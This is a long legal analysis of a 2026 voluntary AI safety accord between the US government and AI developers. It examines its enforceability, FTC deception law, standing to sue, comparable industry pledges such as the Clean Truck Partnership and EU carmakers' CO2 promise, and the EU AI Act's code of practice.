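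Withholding money could be more effective than suing. The order named a $42.45 billion broadband program, more than $21 billion of which might go to purposes other than building networks. California could afford to lose its share more easily than a small rural state, so the threat might discourage some legislatures from regulating AI without invalidating any state law. But to attach such a condition to a grant, an agency would have to show that Congress had allowed it to consider a state's AI laws when handing out broadband money.

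Congress could override state AI laws by passing a statute. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft Great American AI Act would override, for three years unless Congress renewed the provision, state laws on how developers build models. It would leave in place state rules on how people use AI, along with general consumer-protection and civil rights laws. Its sponsors split the package into eleven bills, none of which had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

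### Declining to prosecute and suspending a statute

Officials cannot change a statute by agreement, but they can often choose not to enforce it. Prosecutors don't have enough staff to pursue every violation. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The Court left open whether courts could review a non-enforcement policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its duties under the statute.

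The Constitution also requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". When the postmaster general refused to pay contractors money that Congress had awarded them, the Supreme Court held in *Kendall v. United States ex rel. Stokes* (1838) that this duty does not imply a power to forbid a law's execution. An official who declines to prosecute leaves the law in force for a successor to enforce, while one who suspends a law tells people that they no longer have to obey it.

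The Justice Department's 2013 guidance on marijuana stayed within this limit. The department told federal prosecutors to concentrate on matters such as sales to children, which gave businesses in states with legal marijuana some comfort. But it also warned that the guidance provided no defense to a federal charge. The department was always free to withdraw the guidance, and did so in 2018.

The TikTok letters of 2025 went much further. In 2024 Congress had prohibited app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app by 19 January 2025. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified that a sale was well under way and that binding agreements were in place. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January. Three days later Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it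 for 75 days, without making the required certification. He later renewed the order several times.

The Justice Department also wrote to Apple, Google and other companies, telling them that they had not violated the law and that it was "irrevocably relinquishing" claims against them for the period in question. The attorney general reasoned that the law should not be read to interfere with the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs.

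That argument is weak. Congress passed the law to deal with a national security threat and decided how much delay to allow. Under Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* opinion, the president was acting against Congress's expressed will. In the letters, the administration told companies in advance that they could do what the statute prohibited and tried to stop later administrations from disagreeing, which goes beyond setting priorities. The attorney general can settle claims on behalf of the United States, but it is doubtful that this power includes releasing companies from a law before they violate it.

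The companies took a considerable legal risk by relying on the letters. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each user, so supporting an app with 170 million American users could in theory cost $850 billion. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, which is longer than the rest of Trump's term. No administration has tried to collect, and a court might think it unfair to punish companies that had a written assurance from the attorney general. But *Merrill*, in which Idaho farmers lost their crop insurance because of a government agent's mistake, suggests that the companies should not count on that argument.

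A similar assurance could easily accompany an AI agreement. Suppose Congress required independent audits, and Commerce Department officials decided to investigate developers with no auditor before those already following the Accord. This would be an ordinary enforcement priority. But if the officials announced that the Accord's six signatories need not comply with the audit law and would never owe a penalty, they would be suspending the statute for those companies. A signatory's lawyer should treat such an assurance as evidence of the current administration's plans and keep complying with the law.

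### Promises about future regulation

If a later version of the Accord promised that the government would not regulate developers, Congress could still regulate them. One Congress cannot prevent a later one from passing an ordinary law, and the president has even less power to do so. He can promise to veto a bill, but Congress can override the veto, and the promise would not bind his successor. He also cannot promise that an agency will ignore a duty that Congress has imposed on it. If a statute requires the Commerce Department to issue a rule by a certain date, an agreement with Nvidia does not remove the deadline.

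Even a binding contract would leave Congress free to change the law, although the government might owe damages. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones, partly by promising favorable accounting treatment. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, and some of the institutions collapsed. In *Winstar*, the Supreme Court held that the government owed damages because it had contractually accepted the risk of such a change, but the new law still applied. An AI developer with a clear and properly authorized contract might hope for similar compensation if Congress later changed the rules. The Accord is almost certainly not a contract, so it would not give a developer a basis for that claim.

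## Who can enforce a commitment or challenge it in court

Companies sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce. The best evidence on how often they do comes from the 2023 White House commitments, which sixteen companies had accepted by July 2024, when Apple joined.

### Whether companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models or ran a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

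The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. Among the other companies that later signed the Accord, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%. (xAI had not joined the 2023 commitments.) The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero and none earned full marks. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores.

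A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Other scores were generous. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them only because they made no models that produce either.

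The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anyone's behavior. Every company reported what its models can do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better.

In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests at the time. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The companies had promised in Seoul to be transparent with the public but had set no deadline, so the accusation was hard to prove or refute.

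The Accord will be harder to score than either, because outsiders might learn that a company hired an auditor but not what the auditor found.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads its customers, even if the company had no legal duty to make the promise in the first place. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Suppose a developer advertises that an independent auditor tests all its frontier models before release, and then releases one that no auditor has seen. Under a policy dating from 1983, the FTC would have to establish three elements:

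1. **A misleading statement, omission or practice.** The advertisement describes something that did not happen. The FTC does not have to prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone.
2. **A reasonable interpretation.** Customers acting reasonably would understand "all" to include the new model. The developer could not defend itself with an unusual meaning of "tests" that it had kept to itself.
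3. **Materiality.** The statement must be likely to affect customers' decisions, as it would if a hospital chose the model because of the audit. The FTC generally presumes that express claims are material.

The Accord's main clauses would fail at the first step. If Nvidia says that each company "should" have an external auditor, it is giving an opinion about good practice. That opinion would mislead people only if Nvidia did not hold it, or if readers reasonably took it to mean that Nvidia already had an auditor. By contrast, if Nvidia says it "will appoint an auditor by 1 March", anyone can check on 2 March whether it did. The signatories' statement that they are "committed" to the controls is somewhere between an opinion and a checkable promise. The FTC would have a much stronger case if a company repeated that statement in sales material as a description of what it does.

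The FTC has enforced promises about voluntary codes before. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Among other things, the FTC alleged that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry group's code of conduct. Although the code was voluntary, Google was not free to misrepresent whether it followed it.

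Google had to pay because it was already under an FTC order from the previous year. A first offender usually pays no penalty for a deceptive statement and typically settles by accepting an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids it to repeat the deception and may require outside assessments. The Supreme Court also held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC's main power to seek court injunctions does not allow it to recover customers' money. Violating an existing order can cost much more. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of a 2012 privacy order. A developer that broke an Accord promise might therefore pay nothing at first but still come under an order that makes a version of the promise binding.

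The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if the company made no promise. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. This power applies equally to Microsoft and to the companies that signed the Accord. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act, so neither power helps a disappointed customer unless the commissioners act.

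### The 2026 FTC investigation

On 30 September 2026, the day after the president posted the Accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, so the Accord cannot have prompted it. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that a senior official said the agency was investigating alleged unfair or deceptive acts.

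Two weeks later the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, each was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials matter most for a deception case because investigators can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its engineers wrote about them.

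The FTC had not said whether it had found a violation when *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported on the investigation. The subpoenas suggest that the investigation is serious, but many investigations end without a case. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also belongs to the White House's new AI task force, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Because he helps to coordinate the president's AI policy, he may be slow to announce that companies have broken promises the president endorsed, though these subpoenas are some evidence that he is willing to press the companies.

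### State law and the Public Citizen suit

State attorneys general do not answer to the president, and most can enforce consumer laws much like the FTC's. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In September the state asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

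California's unfair competition law also lets private parties sue, including over a company's public defense of its own conduct. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that an activist could sue Nike over allegedly false press releases and letters about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. A developer could likewise be sued over a press release about its audits if it aimed the release at customers and made factual claims about its own operations.

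On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits used this law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they asked for an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are violating California's policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorized access to computers. Much of their evidence comes from the companies, including a securities filing made two days before the suit, in which Anthropic wrote that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

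This claim rests on dangerous conduct, so the plaintiffs would not have to prove a broken promise. To bring it, though, they must show that they lost money or property, which California's law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That may be enough in a California court. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted that a doctors' association had lost something of value when its staff spent time countering an insurer's policy.

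The requested order is a bigger obstacle. California judges can deny relief under this law if granting it would make them do a regulator's job, and an injunction against "more capable" models would come close to that. A judge might have to decide whether a model that is better at chemistry but worse at hacking counts as more capable, and repeat that decision for every release by five companies. The companies can also argue that California's legislature considered frontier AI and chose to require safety frameworks and incident reports without banning further development. A narrower order, for example against testing hacking agents without adequate containment, would be easier to justify and supervise.

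Investors can also sue under federal securities law over a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, if the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about its truth and the investors lost money as a result. Broad statements of good intentions rarely meet this test. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after violating its ethics code, shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in 2017 because the code expressed aspirations and did not guarantee that everyone would live up to them. A court would probably read most of the Accord the same way. But telling investors that an auditor had approved a model when no audit had taken place would be a false statement of fact, not an aspiration.

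Shareholders can also sue directors on a company's behalf for failing to supervise it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a suit against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, which had no board-level system for monitoring food safety before an outbreak that killed three people. Directors of a Delaware AI developer could face a similar claim if they never received reports on dangerous models. The Accord's proposal for a board committee might then help show what the directors knew they ought to do, but their duty would come from Delaware law.

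### Who has standing to challenge an agreement

A person who thinks an agreement is unlawful can challenge it in federal court only if they have standing. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy.

A small developer has trouble meeting this test as long as the Accord remains a bare promise. If its customers demanded Accord-style audits, it would lose business because of their preferences, and a ruling against the Accord might not change those. The developer could meet the test more easily if the Commerce Department refused it an export license because it had no audit. The government would then have caused the loss, and a court could remedy it by setting the refusal aside.

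A company excluded from a government program sometimes has standing to sue without proving that it would have succeeded on equal terms. In 1993 the Supreme Court let white contractors challenge a Florida city's rule reserving some contracts for minority-owned businesses, because the rule kept them from competing equally. A security company that officials refused to consider as a "trusted partner" under the June order might argue that its rivals got an unfair head start. It would still have to identify a law that the officials broke, since the order itself creates no enforceable rights.

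Indirect economic harm can also be enough for standing. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed fuel producers to challenge federal approval of California's rules for carmakers. The rules did not regulate fuel producers, but they could sue because fewer gasoline cars would mean lower fuel sales. By similar reasoning, a company that rents out computing power might have standing to challenge a binding federal limit on AI training.

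Members of the public are in the weakest position. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that doctors who opposed the abortion drug mifepristone could not challenge decisions that made it easier to obtain, because the decisions did not require them to prescribe or use it. The Court added that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a policy. Public Citizen's argument about diverted resources has a reasonable chance in California's courts, but it would therefore face serious difficulty in federal court. Someone who fears that weak federal testing will lead to a disaster has an even harder case, because federal courts require a threatened injury to be imminent.

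### What a court can review

An injured plaintiff also needs a government decision to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, generally covers only final agency action. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court explained that the agency must have finished deciding, and that its decision must determine rights or obligations or have other legal consequences. An official's speech in favor of the Accord would not qualify, but a written policy of treating developers without auditors more harshly might, as the workplace-safety case against OSHA shows.

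Agencies cannot always avoid review by choosing an unusual form of action. In June 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relabeled four old decisions about California's emissions standards as "rules", a label that would let Congress cancel them through a fast-track procedure. California sued, arguing that the relabeling was final agency action and that the EPA had exceeded its powers. On 2 September, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and ordered the EPA to restore the old labels while the case continued, as described in Mondaq's *Clearing The Air*.

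The president is harder to sue. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), a dispute over the count that decides how many House seats each state gets, the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress had not named him in the act, and the justices would not assume it meant to subject him to review under it. So a challenger could not use the act to challenge Trump's signing of the Accord.

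Challengers usually wait for a subordinate to carry out the president's decision and then sue that official. The business groups in *Reich* did this when they challenged President Clinton's order on striking workers, and the court heard their claim even though the Administrative Procedure Act did not provide for it. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court made claims outside the Act harder to win by confining them to cases in which an agency has gone entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Justice Kavanaugh compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass". No statute specifically prohibits most of what officials might do with the Accord.

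### Finding out what the terms are

A developer cannot easily challenge terms it has never seen. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses, without showing any injury beyond the refusal. The Justice Department's TikTok letters became public in July 2025 after Tony Tan, a software engineer, requested them under the act.

The act covers the Commerce Department and the NSA, but not the president or his closest advisers, so a requester should ask the agencies for their copies of the June order's framework. Agencies may withhold properly classified information and companies' confidential business information, so the thresholds for dangerous hacking skills would probably stay secret. But an agency must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. It would have more trouble explaining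 why national security requires hiding the length of a review or a company's right to withdraw.

When the president or an agency sets up an advisory group that includes outsiders, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 normally requires the group to announce its meetings, hold them in public, publish its papers and have a balanced membership. The committee of about ten people that Trump described could fall under the act if it included company executives and advised him. The Super Intelligence Force would be exempt if all its members are federal officials.

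The companies' own standards meetings would probably be exempt too. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the act did not apply to an American Bar Association committee that the department regularly consulted about judicial candidates, because the association had created the committee and the government did not run it. The six companies could likewise send their conclusions to the White House without opening their meetings to the public. The justices did agree, however, that Public Citizen had standing to sue, because being refused information that the act might require the government to disclose was a sufficient injury.

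### The Clean Truck Partnership

California's experience with truck makers shows how quickly the parties to a negotiated commitment can change their positions. Between 2021 and 2023, the California Air Resources Board adopted strict emissions rules for heavy trucks. The manufacturers believed some of the rules were unlawful and had sued over one. After nine months of talks, the two sides announced the Clean Truck Partnership in July 2023. The board agreed to give the companies more time and to bring its standards closer to federal ones. In return, the companies promised to meet the California rules and not to challenge them in court.

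The companies promised in unusually strong terms to comply "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation" over the California Air Resources Board's authority, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025). The wording mattered because the federal Clean Air Act bars California from setting vehicle emissions standards unless the EPA grants it a waiver. One of the companies' promises was to sell only zero-emission trucks in the state from the 2036 model year, under a rule for which the board never got a waiver. The agreement contained no penalties. Executives from Daimler, PACCAR and Volvo praised it at the time.

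Outsiders brought the first suit in December 2024. A conservative business group and trucking operators that buy such vehicles alleged that the board and the manufacturers had formed a cartel to phase out internal-combustion engines, as Fox Business' *Conservative business group alleges California set up illegal cartel* reported. They could point to an ordinary economic injury, which most critics of the Accord cannot.

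The signatories turned against the agreement after June 2025, when President Trump signed resolutions of Congress canceling several of California's waivers. In early August the Justice Department told three manufacturers to stop complying. It argued that the board could not avoid federal law by "disguising its enforcement of vehicle emissions regulations as an 'agreement'". Four manufacturers then sued the board, and the federal government joined them.

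The FTC had meanwhile been investigating the manufacturers under antitrust law. Its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) objected that four companies with about 99% of the heavy-truck market had signed one document limiting what they could sell. The agency wrote that if one of them enforced those limits against another, this would amount to "a de facto delegation of regulatory authority to private entities". It also criticized the manufacturers' promise to comply even if the board lacked authority, which FTC staff called the "Dead Hand Provision", because California's voters had no obvious way to change it.

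The FTC closed the investigation without suing anyone. It had negotiated written commitments from the manufacturers to ignore the restrictions in their agreement with another government agency and never to sign a similar one. The commitments included reporting obligations.

#### The rulings so far

On 27 October 2025 the board sued the manufacturers for breach of contract and asked a state court to order them to comply. Four days later, Judge Dena Coggins temporarily barred the board from enforcing the partnership in the separate federal case. She found "serious questions" about whether federal law overrode the agreement, which is a lower standard than finding that the manufacturers would probably win. The board's lawsuit also gave the manufacturers an injury to point to, because until then the board could argue that they had already abandoned the agreement and faced no harm.

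Coggins refused to block the emissions rules themselves, because the board was letting companies sell trucks that met only federal standards. She also refused to block Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order telling state agencies to keep working toward the partnership's goals and to favor cooperative manufacturers in purchasing. The agencies had not yet acted on the order, so any injuries were "neither concrete nor ripe". The board said it was pleased that the court had rejected most of the claims, according to FreightWaves' *Judge blocks CARB’s Clean Truck Partnership enforcement*.

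Both sides in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board* asked for a final judgment in the spring of 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database. On 9 October the administration was still urging a judge to strike down California's efforts, according to *Feds Say Calif. 'Clean Trucks' Pact Usurps Emissions Rules* (Chiem, 2026). The outsiders' suit, which the federal government had also joined, moved from Illinois to California in November 2025.

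The case is not evidence that a court would strike down the Accord, because Coggins relied on a federal statute that overrides state emissions standards, and no comparable law overrides a federal agreement about AI safety. The case is more useful as a warning about drafting, because the board treated the truck makers' agreement as a contract and asked a court to enforce it even though it had no penalty clause. The board had a better basis for seeking enforcement than the federal government would have with the Accord, since both sides had made specific promises and the board had given something in return.

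A company that signs an agreement knows its terms and bears its burdens, so it is often best placed to challenge it. If a future AI agreement barred signatories from contesting the government's authority, it would leave any challenge to outsiders with weaker claims to standing. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause, but the manufacturers' free speech objection to their own promise not to sue remains undecided, because Coggins did not need to reach it.

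### Limits that nobody can invoke

Officials can therefore exceed their authority without anyone being able to sue them. If they had no power to delay GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI was the obvious plaintiff, but it had agreed to the limited release and wanted to stay on good terms with the government. A business that had planned to use the model could show a loss, but the government would reply that OpenAI had made the decision. A citizen who objected to unlawful government action on principle could not show an injury.

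Promises not to enforce a law are even harder to challenge, since the companies that receive them have no reason to complain. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Texas and Louisiana lacked standing to sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants, even though the states said its policy cost them money. The Court left open the possibility of standing if officials abandoned enforcement entirely. A competitor that had spent money to obey the law might also have a better claim to standing than a state. But if officials quietly excused the Accord's signatories from an audit statute, the matter might never reach a court.

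There are good reasons for these rules. Without them, anyone who disliked a policy could ask a judge to run it, and officials could hardly hold an informal conversation with a company. Congress can still investigate, withhold money or pass a law, though its individual members usually cannot sue over damage to the institution's powers. But because the rules block many lawsuits, a lack of them is very weak evidence that an agreement is lawful. A government lawyer reviewing an agreement has to apply the legal limits even when no plaintiff is likely to appear, because the agreement may get no other review.

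## The same question in the European Union, Germany and the United Kingdom

In the steel-import case, the D.C. Circuit accepted the foreign producers' letters largely because nobody could enforce them. That argument carries less weight in EU law, because the European Commission can exceed its powers even by signing a nonbinding document. A British minister can usually sign such a document without statutory authority. German courts tolerate informal bargains between government and industry but require parliament itself to decide matters that seriously affect fundamental rights.

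### European Union: essential elements and the *Meroni* limits

EU laws normally need the agreement of the elected European Parliament and the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and carries them out. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission supplement or amend the law's non-essential elements. The law itself must settle the essential elements and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power it delegates.

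The Court of Justice explained what counts as essential in *Parliament v Council* (2012), which it decided under an earlier version of the rule. The Council had a power to add practical detail to the EU's border code. It used that power to let border guards on joint sea patrols stop, search and seize ships and take those aboard to another country. The Court annulled the decision because only the legislature could adopt rules that required weighing conflicting interests and could seriously interfere with fundamental rights. It also held that what counts as essential must be based on objective factors that a court can review, rejecting the Council's argument that lawmakers could decide this for themselves.

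Some of the rules were labelled "non-binding" guidelines, but this made no difference because each patrol had to follow them as part of its operational plan. The judges left the rules in force until Parliament and the Council could replace them, which they did in 2014.

By the same reasoning, an EU law on AI could let the Commission choose evaluation methods, but the legislature itself would have to decide whether officials may order a model off the market, and on what grounds. This is stricter than the American test, under which Congress can delegate almost any choice if it supplies an intelligible principle. In the EU, some choices must stay with the legislature however much guidance it gives.

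EU law also limits who may receive a delegated power. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, wanted to control the price of scrap metal and left much of the work to two private-law bodies. These bodies set the contributions that steelmakers using scrap had to pay. The Italian steel company Meroni objected that nobody had explained how they had calculated its bill. Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, recounts how the Court annulled the demand for payment in 1958. The High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers that a court could check against objective criteria, because delegating a wide discretion "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility".

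The facts resemble those of the American telephone-subsidy case, which the FCC won because it had the final say over a private company's figures. The High Authority could also refuse to approve the scrap bodies' decisions, but the Court thought this left it with too little control. A private AI standards body with broad discretion would therefore face a greater legal risk in the EU than in the United States.

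The Court has allowed public agencies more discretion. After the financial crisis, lawmakers let the European Securities and Markets Authority restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall) when it threatened financial stability. Britain challenged this power and lost in 2014. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) explains that the judges found enough conditions on the agency's discretion and noted that, unlike the private-law bodies in *Meroni*, the agency had been created by the EU legislature. So the EU could probably give a public AI agency emergency powers over models, but the ruling would not support giving the same powers to a body run by developers.

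Even a non-binding agreement can breach these rules. In *Council v Commission* (2016), the Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding text on Switzerland's financial contribution to EU member states. Deciding whether the text served the EU's interests was a policy choice, and the Commission had made it without the Council's approval. The Council has a role in foreign relations that it does not have in talks with companies, so the ruling would not automatically cover an agreement with Google. But the Commission could not defend such an agreement merely by arguing that it was non-binding.

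### The 2003 rule on self-regulation

For thirteen years, the European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003) explicitly restricted the use of self-regulation and co-regulation. In self-regulation, companies or other private groups adopt common guidelines for themselves. In co-regulation, a law sets objectives and entrusts recognized private parties with achieving them. Point 17 ruled out both arrangements where "fundamental rights or important political options are at stake", or where the same rules had to apply in every member state.

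A European version of the Accord would have been hard to reconcile with point 17, since how much catastrophic risk the public should bear is plainly an important political option. According to the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003), one parliamentary committee wanted to go further and have Parliament reserve the right to sue over self-regulatory rules that encroached on lawmakers' powers.

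A reviewer can no longer rely on point 17 because a new agreement replaced the old one in 2016. *Private Regulation in EU Better Regulation* (Verbruggen, 2017) found that the new agreement does not mention self-regulation or co-regulation. Only non-binding guidance for Commission officials remains. The digital-rights group EDRi had objected to the draft agreement because it dropped the safeguard for fundamental rights. The treaty's limits on delegation still apply, but they concern public power, which companies do not exercise when they only make promises about their own conduct.

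The old rule may not have prevented much anyway, because the EU rarely used either method. Verbruggen cites a finding that by 2008 the EU had adopted no environmental agreements of the kind the Commission proposed in 2002. He gives advertising as a more successful example. In the early 1990s the Commission warned advertisers that it might seek detailed legislation unless they coordinated their national codes, and in 1992 they set up a European body that did so.

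### The car makers' promise on carbon dioxide

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised to cut the average emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations promised to reach the same figure by 2009, as the European Parliament and Council (2009) recall in the preamble to the law that followed. The European Commission endorsed ACEA's promise in its *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (1999). A recommendation has no binding force under the treaties, so the Commission could issue one without a new law.

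The car makers' promise was far more precise than the Accord, with a number, a deadline and an official test for measuring emissions, but they did not keep it. Average emissions fell from 186 grams in 1995 to 158 in 2007, according to Zemo's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force* (2009). By then the industry had cut 28 of the 46 grams it needed to cut by 2008. The average for 2008 was about 154 grams. The European Commission (2010) concluded that the objectives of its strategy, which also relied on labels and taxes, "were only partly achieved".

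The promise may not have caused all of that progress. *How Clean are Europe's Cars* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributes the fuel-saving models of 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes. The group wanted strict rules and so had a reason to play down the promise, but its explanation fits the timing.

One weakness was that the target applied to an association's average, so no single company had broken its word when the average came out too high. BMW could sell heavier cars and hope that Fiat would make up the difference. Competition law encouraged this design. The Commission had accepted the arrangement in 1998 partly because each manufacturer stayed free to choose its own level and compete on technology. The Accord avoids this problem because each company is supposed to have its own controls, but it sets no figure that would show when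 a company has failed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a binding limit of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015. Its preamble explains that the EU would otherwise have missed its goal of 120 grams by 2012. Each manufacturer got a target based on the weight of its cars and had to pay for every gram above it. The official average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early, although part of the fall came from manufacturers exploiting the laboratory test rather than cutting emissions on the road. Developers could exploit fixed evaluations in an AI law in the same way.

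Lawmakers did benefit from the voluntary period, because the Commission published regular figures for each association. Everyone could see the shortfall coming, and the legislature had years of data when it chose a binding number. But the law came eleven years after the promise. A government that accepts a promise from AI developers should decide at the start what it will measure and when it will legislate if the results are poor.

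### The AI Act's code of practice

The EU passed a law on AI before asking companies for undertakings. Article 53 of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

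These duties are short and general, and a code of practice published on 10 July 2025 fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with comments from about a thousand participants. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the code a voluntary tool. The code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk.

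A company that signs can show it complies with the act by following the code. The Commission then focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows the code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter. A company that does not sign must still meet every duty in the act and prove compliance another way.

The Commission lists three of the Accord's six signatories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as having signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and Nvidia are not on the list. Microsoft signed the code but not the Accord.

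Before the experts' text could take on this role, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to assess whether the code adequately covered the act's duties. The Commission and the Board both confirmed that it did. The Commission can still change its assessment, since the code remains subject to monitoring and possible revision, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* notes. The code is meant to serve only until European technical standards for these models are ready, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

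#### Whether the code delegates power to industry

Critics who call the code a delegation to industry can quote Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. When urging companies to sign, she said, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which gave them a better chance to be heard than most participants had.

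Legally, however, the criticism is mostly wrong. Lawmakers imposed the duties, outside experts rather than developers drafted the code, and public bodies decided whether it was good enough. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission rather than an industry body investigates and fines. The code would pass the American private nondelegation test fairly easily, and probably *Meroni* too.

The Commission's offer to signatories resembles the workplace-safety program that OSHA lost in court, because both reward companies for joining. But OSHA asked companies for more than the law required, whereas the code is supposed to describe one way of meeting existing duties. A developer that thinks a measure goes beyond the act can decline to sign and defend its own method of compliance.

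The critics have a better point about how much risk is acceptable. The act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not define an acceptable level. Under the safety chapter, each signatory sets its own criteria and has to justify them, much as companies did under the Seoul commitments. The chapter is stronger than those commitments because the AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but the company still decides first how much risk to accept, which is perhaps the most political choice. Leaving that choice to a code would have been hard to justify under point 17 of the 2003 agreement, because the act defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights.

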